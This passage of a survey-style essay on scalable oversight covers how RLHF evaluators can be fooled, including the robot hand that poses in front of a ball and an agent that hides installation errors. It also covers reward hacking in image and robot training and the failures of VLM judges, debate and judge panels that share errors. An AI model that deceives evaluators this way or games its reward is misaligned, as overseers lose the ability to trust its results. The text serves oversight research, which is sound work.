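Going from π* to π*_obs raises the apparent value J_obs and lowers the true value J, so J_obs − J increases. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall. Deceptive inflation is a rise in overestimation together with a higher apparent value, and overjustification is a fall in underestimation together with a lower true value.

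The theorem rules out a policy that is worse than the best one but wins approval without affecting the evaluator's errors in either of these ways. This result follows largely from the definitions, and the theorem gives no estimate of how often training goes wrong or how badly.

### A grasp, a pose and a sceptic

Suppose a real grasp is worth 10 points and anything else 0. One policy tries to grasp the ball, succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise misses visibly. Another always puts the hand in front of the ball without grasping it. On camera, this looks identical to a successful grasp, and the evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that such a picture shows a real one. The evaluator therefore gives the picture an expected score of 0.8 × 10 = 8 points.

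| | Grasping policy | Posing policy |
|---|---|---|
| True value J | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0 |
| Apparent value J_obs | 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 | 8 |
| Average overestimate | 0 | 8 |
| Average underestimate | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 0 |

Training selects the posing policy, which is clearly deceptive inflation. The policy also meets the definition of overjustification, because it never produces an undervalued grasp and its true value is lower. This is odd, since the policy gives the evaluator no useful information. The same overlap occurs in Lang and colleagues' experiments, where an agent that skips a software installation counts as showing both failures.

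A more suspicious evaluator doesn't help in this example. If the evaluator's belief in a real grasp is b instead of 0.8, the grasping policy has an apparent value of 6b and the posing policy 10b. Posing scores higher for any b above zero because it more reliably produces the picture the evaluator approves.

Suspicion can also cause the other failure. Suppose a third policy grasps the ball and then holds it up to the camera, which removes all doubt but loses 3 points per successful grasp. Its true and apparent values are both 0.6 × 7 = 4.2. When b is 0.3, posing has an apparent value of 3 and plain grasping 1.8, so training selects the third policy. This is overjustification, because the evaluator would have been better off with plain grasping, whose true value is 6.

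Scepticism discourages faking when the agent can instead produce an honest result that the evaluator can recognise. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs software and can suppress the error message if the installation fails. A reported failure carries a penalty of 5 points, and a hidden one 5 + r. An evaluator who sees no message suspects a hidden failure with probability p, so the expected penalty for silence is p(5 + r). Training favours hiding errors only if this is below 5. With r = 5, the agent learns to report its failures when p is above 0.5. In experiments with simulated evaluators, the agent's behaviour switched at the predicted point.

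In all these examples, the evaluator's belief stays fixed while the policy changes. Lang and colleagues show that an evaluator who knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly would judge its average value correctly. If the robot always posed, such an evaluator would know this and disregard the picture. They call this case unrealistic, but the developers took a step towards it in 2017 when they noticed the trick.

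### Working back from approval to values

If the learning system had an accurate model of what evaluators see and believe, it could interpret their praise for the pose as praise for grasping, which is what they thought they saw. Whether this is enough to recover their values depends on what else the evaluators have seen.

Let x be the value of a real grasp and y the value of the pose, with an obvious miss at 0. From the evaluator's choices, the learning system can work out that the ambiguous picture is worth 8. It also knows that the evaluator's belief is 80%, so

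0.8x + 0.2y = 8

The true values, x = 10 and y = 0, fit this equation, but so do x = 7.5 and y = 10, which would make posing better than grasping. No number of further comparisons from the same camera can rule out the second pair.

Lang and colleagues call this leftover freedom the ambiguity. They prove that feedback determines the return up to an added constant and any element of ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**. The set ker **B** contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under each of the evaluator's beliefs, such as raising y by 10 and lowering x by 2.5. The set im **Γ** contains the returns that some assignment of rewards to individual states could produce. If the two sets share only the zero change, the feedback is enough to recover the evaluator's values.

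In the robot example, one clip from the side would be enough to determine x and y, as long as a grasp is worth the same from every angle. The evaluator can see there that the hand holds the ball, so the learning system finds x = 10. The equation then gives y = 0, without the evaluator having to recognize that the pose is deceptive.

Lang and colleagues tried this correction in four small software examples with simulated evaluators whose beliefs they knew exactly. The corrected version found the best policy in three of them, while ordinary training found it in none. Ambiguity remained in one of those three, and the researchers attribute that success to luck. They also construct a case in which some solutions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than uncorrected training.

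Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the learning system's estimate of the belief causes only a small error in the return it infers. If the system in the robot example assumed 70% instead of 80%, it would value the pose at 3.3 points, still well below the 6 that the grasping policy earns on average. But if it assumed 40%, it would value the pose at 6.7, and training would select it again.

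### When everything is in view

A second camera would have exposed the robot's pose, because the picture lacked information that the evaluators needed. In the Müller-Lyer figure, by contrast, both lines are in full view, a photograph from another angle would include the same fins, and the illusion persists even in people who know the truth. The 2017 robot case is closer to missing information, since the white lines worked by adding depth cues. It still resembles an illusion in one way, because the evaluators apparently took the picture for a grasp when they could have said that they were unable to compare the clips.

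Lang and colleagues wrote their theory for missing information, but most of it also applies to an evaluator who misreads a fully visible scene. They allow the belief B to be any probability distribution, so we can set the observation to the whole episode, O(s) = s, and have the evaluator put some probability on an episode other than the one shown. The apparent return, both definitions and the proof of the main theorem stay the same. However, an earlier result that feedback from people who see everything identifies their values no longer applies, because it assumes that they also see everything correctly. The remedy of giving evaluators a fuller view doesn't apply either.

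Recovering values from feedback can actually be easier in this case. When two episodes look identical on camera, the evaluator has to react to them in the same way. When both are fully visible, the reactions may differ a little. Suppose an evaluator is 95% sure that a real grasp is a grasp, and 70% sure that the pose is one. The learning system then has two equations,

0.95x + 0.05y = 9.5
0.7x + 0.3y = 7

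and their only solution is x = 10, y = 0. A partial illusion leaves enough information to undo it. If the pose were perfectly convincing, so that the evaluator was 95% sure in both cases, the two equations would be identical and the ambiguity would return. The strong illusions that annotators report confidently are therefore also the hardest to correct for.

Lang and Forré (2025) explicitly address this kind of misreading in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, and the robot hand is one of their motivating examples. Because nobody really has beliefs about whole episodes, they replace these with beliefs about features such as "the hand has grasped the ball". In each episode, a feature has a true strength and a strength the evaluator believes it has, and the two can differ even when the evaluator sees everything.

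In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator reads pieces of computer code in full and judges them by four features, one of which is a security flaw. One piece contains a flaw that the evaluator overlooks. Because the evaluator never believes a flaw is present, the feedback would be the same whether the evaluator disliked flaws or liked them. Lang and Forré then add a piece of code whose flaw the evaluator notices. This is enough to determine how much the evaluator dislikes flaws, even though the evaluator still overlooks the first one.

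The solution depends on knowing which flaws the evaluator overlooks. A developer could look this up for a famous illusion, but for an uncatalogued one, somebody first has to discover that people misread the scene. Lang and Forré propose that future experiments build the model of human beliefs from a large pretrained model. The results in *HumanVQA* are discouraging on this point, since the models tested there could not usefully predict what people would miss in a photograph.

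### Mistakes that people would have caught

A reward can also be wrong when people's judgement is fine, because the reward model that stands in for human judges may give a high score to something any of them would reject. Both errors can lead to reward hacking, in which a system gets high scores without doing what its developers wanted. The errors need different remedies, and developers can tell them apart by showing people the high-scoring results.

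Image generators provide clear examples of reward model errors. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the generator Janus-Pro with several rewards. One was HPS, a model that predicts which images people prefer. Another came from Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are in the picture. Under every reward, the generator produced malformed images, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

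To find out why the rewards didn't prevent this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one picture that human annotators judged clean and one they judged malformed. They measured each reward model's accuracy as the share of pairs in which it scored the clean picture higher, counting a tie as half.

| Reward model | Clean image higher | Tie | Malformed image higher | Accuracy |
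|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

HPS did little better than chance. Grounding DINO mostly gave both pictures the same score, presumably because it can detect a chair with a bent leg as easily as an intact one. Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward themselves by optimising a VLM's instructions for finding such defects. When they added it to HPS during training, the generator's realism score on the WISE benchmark rose from 0.45 to 0.58, but its aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55.

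The annotators could see the defects, so these are not illusions. People may still be partly responsible for HPS's errors, because it learnt from human choices between images. Someone who compares two pictures quickly may pick the more colourful one without noticing an extra limb, much as radiologists overlooked a gorilla that all of them could see afterwards. A further test could show people the same 202 pairs for a few seconds and ask only which picture they prefer. This would help determine whether HPS learnt from such oversights or failed to learn what people like.

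*RoboReward* (2026) reports similar errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a 2025 model designed to judge a robot's progress. In one video, the task was to move a toy monkey on top of a yellow towel. The model gave full marks even though the final frame showed the monkey held above the towel. It confused "above" with "on", a mistake about depth like the one the evaluators made in 2017, but this time the people who checked the video caught it.

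Luo and colleagues measured the effect of training a robot on errors of this kind. Their simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and a reward model called Robometer scored eight frames from each attempt. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but it also raised the share of attempts in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When the reward came from the simulator's record of the drawers, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. Wrong-drawer failures also increased on a physical robot, from 8.3% of trials before training to 24.2% for policies trained on Robometer.

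Robometer gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.61, successes 0.64 and all attempts together 0.32. Wrong-drawer failures and successes became more common because they scored far above the average attempt, as the formula for the grasp and the pose predicts. The usual checks don't reveal the problem. The success rate rose during training, and Robometer's AUC for telling successes from failures was a respectable 0.85, because most failed attempts achieved very little. Its AUC for telling successes from wrong-drawer failures was 0.54.

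Luo and colleagues propose a check before training starts. A developer runs the untrained policy a few hundred times, labels the outcomes, and compares the average score of each kind of failure with that of the attempts it could replace. If a failure scores higher, training will probably make it more common. The check was right in all nine of their experiments, and they made seven of those predictions before training. In one experiment, the robot had to stack a red cube but sometimes stacked a decoy, and wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%, as predicted. They fixed this by returning every object the instruction didn't mention to its original place, re-rendering the frames and scoring those. Wrong stacks then fell to zero, and success rose from 19% to 82%.

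This check depends on correct labels. Luo and colleagues suggest that, on a physical robot, a person can supply them by watching the videos. This works for drawers because anyone can see which one is open. But that person would have labelled the poses with the hand in front of the ball as successes, so their high scores would have looked correct and the check would have flagged nothing. Labels based on the simulator's record of contact between the fingers and the ball would have been correct.

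## Model judges and debate as substitutes for human eyes

A model could replace the person who labels a robot's videos. Developers already use models as judges to filter training data, choose among other models' outputs and supply rewards for training, largely because models are faster and cheaper than people. A model judge would also correct for human illusions if its mistakes were independent of ours. But it can acquire blind spots from the people who train and test it, and it may share others with the model it supervises.

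### How a blind spot could reach the judge

Human labels are the most obvious source of shared illusions, since a judge that learns from people's answers may learn their mistakes too. Classifiers picked up the biases of ImageNet's labelling procedure, and approval from misled evaluators seems to have been enough to teach a robot to appear to grasp an object without doing so. A VLM trained on people's answers to colour illusions only partly acquired the illusions. None of these experiments used the trained model as a judge, so we can only infer that a judge would pass an illusion on to the models it supervises.

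People can also introduce a blind spot when they test a judge, commonly by measuring how often it agrees with human verdicts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier work in which strong language models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. Such a test has the same flaw as a consensus label, so a developer who keeps the judge with the highest agreement favours judges that share human illusions, even if those judges never learnt from human labels. How much this matters depends on how many test items mislead people, which developers seldom know.

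A judge may also make the same mistakes as the model it supervises, because both learnt from similar data by similar methods. Several teams have measured this overlap directly on text, but the claim that it extends to judges of images is mostly inferred from their results.

### Does the judge use the image?

A VLM can often guess from the wording alone which answer is right, so a judge might score well without using the picture. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) audits nine VLM judges for this on 242 questions from four datasets. Suppose a written explanation correctly puts a chart's bar at 40. The researchers write a false version that puts the bar at 60 and sounds just as plausible, and then measure two things.

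The Verdict Grounding Score (VGS) tests whether a verdict follows an edit that reverses the truth. The judge assesses the false explanation twice, once with the original chart and once with a chart edited so that the bar really is at 60. Its verdict should change. Some judges react to any change in the file, so the researchers subtract the share of verdicts that change when they merely re-encode the image:

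VGS = share changed by the edit − share changed by re-encoding

The grounded-error detection rate (GEDR) uses only the original chart. It is the share of cases in which the judge rates the true explanation above the false one. A judge that never uses the image has a VGS of 0, and its GEDR is at most about 0.5 because it can only guess which explanation is true.

| Judge | Mean VGS | Mean GEDR |
|---|---|---|
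| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| InternVL3 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | −0.01 | 0.48 |

An auditor who had only the VGS column might discard the bottom half of the table for ignoring the image. That could be a false alarm, because a judge may read the original bar correctly and then fail to register the edit. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that, under certain assumptions, GEDR equals the share of details that the judge reads correctly in the original images, and that the loss of reading accuracy after the edit is

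missed edits = GEDR − VGS − share changed by re-encoding

For Gemini-3.5-Flash, this is 0.87 − 0.70 − 0.03 = 0.14. GEDR was at least as high as VGS in 35 of the 36 judge-dataset combinations. On the two larger datasets, the typical judge acted on only 54% of the edits to details it could otherwise read.

In six of the 36 combinations, VGS was below 0.20 although GEDR was above 0.5, so the judge was using the image despite the low VGS. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-Vision detected every inserted error on 22 science questions (GEDR 1.00) but had a VGS of 0.00. This was partly due to the scoring, because the judge's ratings changed after the edit but not enough to cross the threshold between rejecting and accepting.

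Replacing the picture with a blank one is a simpler test, but it can mislead in the other direction. The four proprietary judges changed 77% of their verdicts when the image was blank and 57% when it was a picture of something else.

Neither VGS nor GEDR predicted how well a judge would choose among several answers. On the chart questions, Claude-Sonnet-4.5 picked an answer that contradicted the image 11% of the time, the lowest rate among the eight judges compared, despite its low VGS. VisualPRM-8B did so 42% of the time and Llama-3.2-Vision 71%. Developers who need a judge to select answers should therefore test it on that task.

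The inserted errors in this audit are plain contradictions that a person can see. People checked 100 of the edits and approved them all. With an illusion, VGS can be badly misleading. For example, the top line of a Müller-Lyer figure, with the outward fins, might be just short enough to look equal to the bottom one. "The lines are equal" is then false, but a judge with human-like vision accepts it. If an edit lengthens the top line until the two are equal, the statement becomes true, but the judge rejects it because the top line now looks longer. The judge gets a perfect VGS because its verdict changed with the edit, even though it was wrong both times.

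GEDR would catch this judge, because the judge would rate "the lines are equal" above the true statement about the original figure. Khanbayov and Kurban's proof excludes this case by assuming that a judge's misreadings never exactly match the inserted false value, but an illusion can produce such a match.

### Two debaters and a judge that cannot see

In debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers proposed it as a method of scalable oversight in 2018, hoping that a judge less capable or less well informed than the debaters could find the truth by comparing their arguments. Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, tried this with images. Their judge is a language model that receives only text, so it has no visual illusions of its own.

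Four VLMs with about seven billion parameters each served as debaters. They answered questions from three benchmarks: MME (yes-or-no questions about perception and reasoning), MMMU (questions that need college-level knowledge) and MathVista (mathematics with figures). Two models debated only when their answers differed. Each defended its own answer, wrote a detailed description of the image and argued for two rounds. The judge rated each argument for relevance, plausibility and detail, checked it against the same debater's description, and chose an answer.

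The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model tries to convince the judge while the judge asks it questions. The table gives accuracy on the questions where the debaters disagreed.

| Model | Judge after debate | Judge after consultancy | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 60.5% | 59.9% | 55.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 58.6% | 55.3% | 45.2% |
| Molmo-D | 58.7% | 51.7% | 37.7% |
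| Molmo-O | 59.3% | 46.5% | 30.7% |

Debate improved on every model's own answers. The gain was 5.5 points for the strongest debater, and consultancy achieved nearly all of it. The judge has 32 billion parameters, so its only weakness was that it couldn't see the image, and part of the improvement probably comes from its better reasoning. When one debater was much better than its opponent, as with Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo-O on MME, the judge was less accurate than the better model answering alone.

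The judge's written reasons were also useful as training data. Adhikari and Lapata trained two VLMs on reasons from some of the benchmarks and tested the models on another. Average accuracy rose from 45.3% to 52.1% for LLaVA-1.5, which had not taken part in the debates, and from 63.2% to 67.5% for LLaVA-OneVision.

If both debaters misperceive the image in the same way, they give the same answer and no debate takes place. Suppose that two models are both right on 60 questions out of 100, give the same wrong answer on 10 and disagree on 30. A judge that decides 60% of the disagreements correctly adds 18 right answers, for a total of 78. Even a perfect judge could reach only 90, because it would never see the 10 shared mistakes. Nothing distinguishes these mistakes from the 60 correct agreements. Since the training data came only from debates, training did not reinforce the shared mistakes,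 but nothing in the method would correct them.

Debaters can also misperceive an image in different ways. The judge then chooses between two wrong answers, although on multiple-choice questions it was allowed to reject both. When only one debater is wrong, the outcome depends on the descriptions, and Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model can mislead the judge with an invented description. A text-only judge that reads about two lines with fins may also recall that such lines are equal, which would favour the wrong debater if the figure was redrawn with unequal lines.

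### Giving the judge the image

Adhikari and Lapata suggest letting the judge see part of the image so that it can check the descriptions. But a judge that has the image may not rely on it when it also has an explanation to read. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 VLM judges an image, a question and a proposed answer, sometimes with an ordinary explanation supporting the answer. Adding the explanation lowered the share of wrong answers the judges rejected from 42.4% to 29.7%, and the share of correct answers they rejected from 23.3% to 12.6%.

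The explanations therefore made the judges more lenient without clearly changing how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the change. This leniency matters more when verdicts serve as rewards, because every wrong answer the judge accepts teaches the model to repeat it. But two of the newer judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected slightly more wrong answers when they had an explanation.

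Elasky and colleagues studied debate as a source of reward labels when the judge can see everything. They used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract coloured-grid puzzles. Hidden tests or solutions determine the correct answers, so the answer key involves no human judgement. A stronger model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker judge labels the solution correct or incorrect.

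The study compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic. It scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 points. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

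Two conditions separated the successful pairs from the others. The critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the unsuccessful pairs, the judges did their own checking in 61% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed without a critic, but in only 16% to 53% of those with one. With only five pairs, this pattern is plausible but not established.

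If the pattern also holds for images, both protocols would handle shared illusions poorly, because a picture that misleads both critic and judge leaves the critic with no advantage. Adhikari and Lapata's models debate only when they disagree, so a shared mistake never reaches the judge. In the other protocol, the critic assesses every solution, so a shared mistake reaches the judge with the critic's approval. Most of the critics' errors were approvals of wrong solutions. In the successful pairs, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, so the judges probably adopted many of those errors along with the useful objections.

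### Five judges, one vote

A developer who distrusts a single judge can use several and take the majority vote. Suppose five judges answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least three are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 0.942

Suppose five model judges decide by majority vote, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the panel is right about 94% of the time. If all five always make the same errors, the panel is right only 80% of the time, so paying for four extra judges doesn't improve accuracy.

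A panel with a few shared illusions lies between these extremes. Suppose 10% of the questions mislead all five judges, and each judge is right on eight ninths of the remaining questions, with independent errors. Each judge is still right 80% of the time overall.

| How the judges err | Majority right | Unanimous verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 94.2% | 99.9% |
| Together on 10% of questions, independently on the rest | 89.0% | 83.3% |
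| Always together | 80% | 80% |

Adding judges can't raise the middle panel's accuracy above 90%. Its majority verdict is right 97% of the time when the judges disagree, but only 83% of the time when they are unanimous. If a developer sent only the disputed questions to a person for review, the review would cover the more reliable verdicts and none of the illusions.

Real panels also lose most of the benefit of numbers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

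n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the questions, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If the judges had been independent, the predicted accuracy of the majority vote was about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 questions. Better ways of combining the votes, including Dawid-Skene, recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

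Unanimity was still informative here, unlike in the hypothetical panel with shared illusions. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 questions, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. But independent judges of this quality would almost never agree unanimously on a wrong answer, and these judges did so on 29 of the 319 questions.

Kohli's answer key is the majority answer of 100 human annotators, so a judge is marked wrong when it disagrees with most people. The judges may have been right on some of the 51 questions counted as joint errors. The experiment measures how much the judges' errors overlap, but it can't detect errors they share with people.

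### More capable models, more similar errors

As models improve, their remaining errors seem to overlap more, so better models may still need checking. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* using CAPA, an extension of error consistency. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, so it measures shared illusions better than error consistency does.

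CAPA has the same form as κ but uses the models' probabilities for each option. Observed agreement is how often two models would give the same answer if each drew its answers from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is how often they would agree if they were independent and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are each right 70% of the time on four-option questions, expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.52. If their observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is (0.64 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.25.

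Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 language models on two sets of difficult text questions. They compared each model with models of similar accuracy from other developers, so that copying within a company could not explain the result. Errors became more alike as accuracy rose. Question difficulty seemed to explain little of this, but mistakes in the answer key may explain some. If the key is wrong, two capable models that both find the right answer would count as sharing an error.

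They also found that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. Across nine judges, the average correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received was 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, since the more similar models were often more accurate. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

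Stronger models also gained less from training on a weaker model's labels when the two models were more similar. A weaker model whose errors differ from the stronger model's can supply knowledge that the stronger model lacks. All these results are correlations, because the experiments didn't change a model's similarity to test the effect.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate two causes of shared error. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

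FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second comes from the models' similarity. If both models accept 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, FA is 4% + 5.8% = 9.8%. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces FA to 8.2%. Halving both error rates while keeping ρ at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%.

The two values of ρ come from the paper's tests of 15 models on text, which used simple classifiers trained to read a verdict on each claim from a model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, the average ρ was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for those from different families, and false agreement was 9.8% and 8.9%. With another type, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). So using a judge from a different company helps little if that judge is less accurate.

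### Why the judges' own answers are not enough

A developer without an answer key can look for contradictions. Exactly one of the claims "The two lines have the same length" and "The two lines differ in length" is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. Gorbett and colleagues call the fraction of such cases the consistency floor, because the true rate of shared error can't be lower.

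The method misses an error when a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent with each other. After adjusting for the models' tendency to answer "yes", Gorbett and colleagues found that contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the dataset. The remaining errors probably include illusions, since someone who sees one of two equal lines as longer will say that the lines differ and deny that they are equal.

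Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a more general limit for judges that give numerical scores. Each score is the output's true quality plus that judge's error. Suppose every judge on a panel gives a robot's grasp 8 points. The grasp may deserve 8, or it may deserve 2 and every judge overrates it by 6. The scores are the same either way, so the judges' agreement can't distinguish the two cases. In general, adding any amount to an output's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves every score unchanged. No analysis of the scores alone can therefore identify an error that all the judges share.

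Averaging the scores does remove errors that differ between judges. But when a developer picks the highest-scoring of K outputs, the choice favours outputs that the whole panel overrates, much as training favoured the pose that fooled the robot's evaluators. Afrin and Shihab show that the expected overrating of the chosen output, apart from any constant bias, is at most

√(2v ln K)

where v is a bound on the spread of the panel's average error. Going from 2 candidates to 32 raises this limit by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Adding judges reduces v only as far as their errors differ.

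### What could expose a shared mistake

Measuring tools are the most direct remedy for questions of physical fact. A program that counts the pixels between the ends of two lines is not subject to the Müller-Lyer illusion. Afrin and Shihab recommend checking a panel against something other than another language model, such as an exact verifier. But somebody has to decide what to measure and where. If a VLM marks the ends of the lines and includes the fins, the program will measure the wrong thing. Many facts are also not in the picture, such as whether a shadow on a scan is cancer. None of the judge experiments described here gave the judges a measuring tool for an illusion, so the support for this remedy comes mainly from tasks like programming, where tests can settle the answer.

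Giving debating models altered views of an image has some experimental support. *DREAM* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) had VLMs first answer separately, each with the image at a different resolution. It then used the models' confidence to decide which resolutions each would receive in the debate. If a model's confidence fell during the debate, the system restored its most confident earlier answer. This was meant to counter groupthink, in which one model's invented detail spreads to the others. Accuracy on six benchmarks was 1.5% to 3.2% higher than with other forms of debate, but that gain combines the effects of varying the resolution and restoring earlier answers.

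Changing the resolution helps when a detail is too small or irrelevant detail gets in the way, but it doesn't remove the fins from a Müller-Lyer figure. Every model could therefore confidently give the same wrong answer at every resolution, and neither part of the system would react.

Results from Kohli and from Gorbett and colleagues show that varied judges help less than their number suggests. Varying the evidence may help more than varying the brand of model, because a judge given only measurements, one given the whole image and one given isolated parts can go wrong in different ways. This is a reasonable guess, but it is untested. The other option is to make the verdicts more accurate. When Gorbett and colleagues tried to find false claims that two models had both accepted, classifiers trained on the two models' internal activity to tell true claims from false ones worked better than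 a classifier trained specifically to spot shared errors.

Of these remedies, only checking a small set of items against measured truth can estimate how often a whole panel is wrong together. The items should be a random sample of all the panel's verdicts, including the unanimous ones. In the example panel with shared illusions, about 17 of every 100 unanimous verdicts are false. Checking 100 unanimous verdicts would estimate that rate to within about seven percentage points, and checking 1,000 would narrow the margin to about two. Rare illusions need larger samples. If only 1% of the unanimous verdicts were false, a sample of 100 would have more than a one-in-three chance of containing no false ones.

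Stronger guarantees require far more data. Afrin and Shihab derived a limit on how much a panel could overrate the best of several outputs, and tested it on mathematics problems with known answers. With 80 pairs of outputs, the limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs. Kohli cites a 2025 proof that when a model judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, statistically correcting its verdicts can at most halve the number of true answers needed.

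The measured set gives a rate of false verdicts but doesn't show which verdicts outside the set are false. To find those, someone has to look for a common cause among the errors in the set, such as a particular shadow or camera angle. Comparing these images with matched controls that lack the suspected cause can then show whether it produced the errors, and the developer can search the rest of the data for images that contain it.
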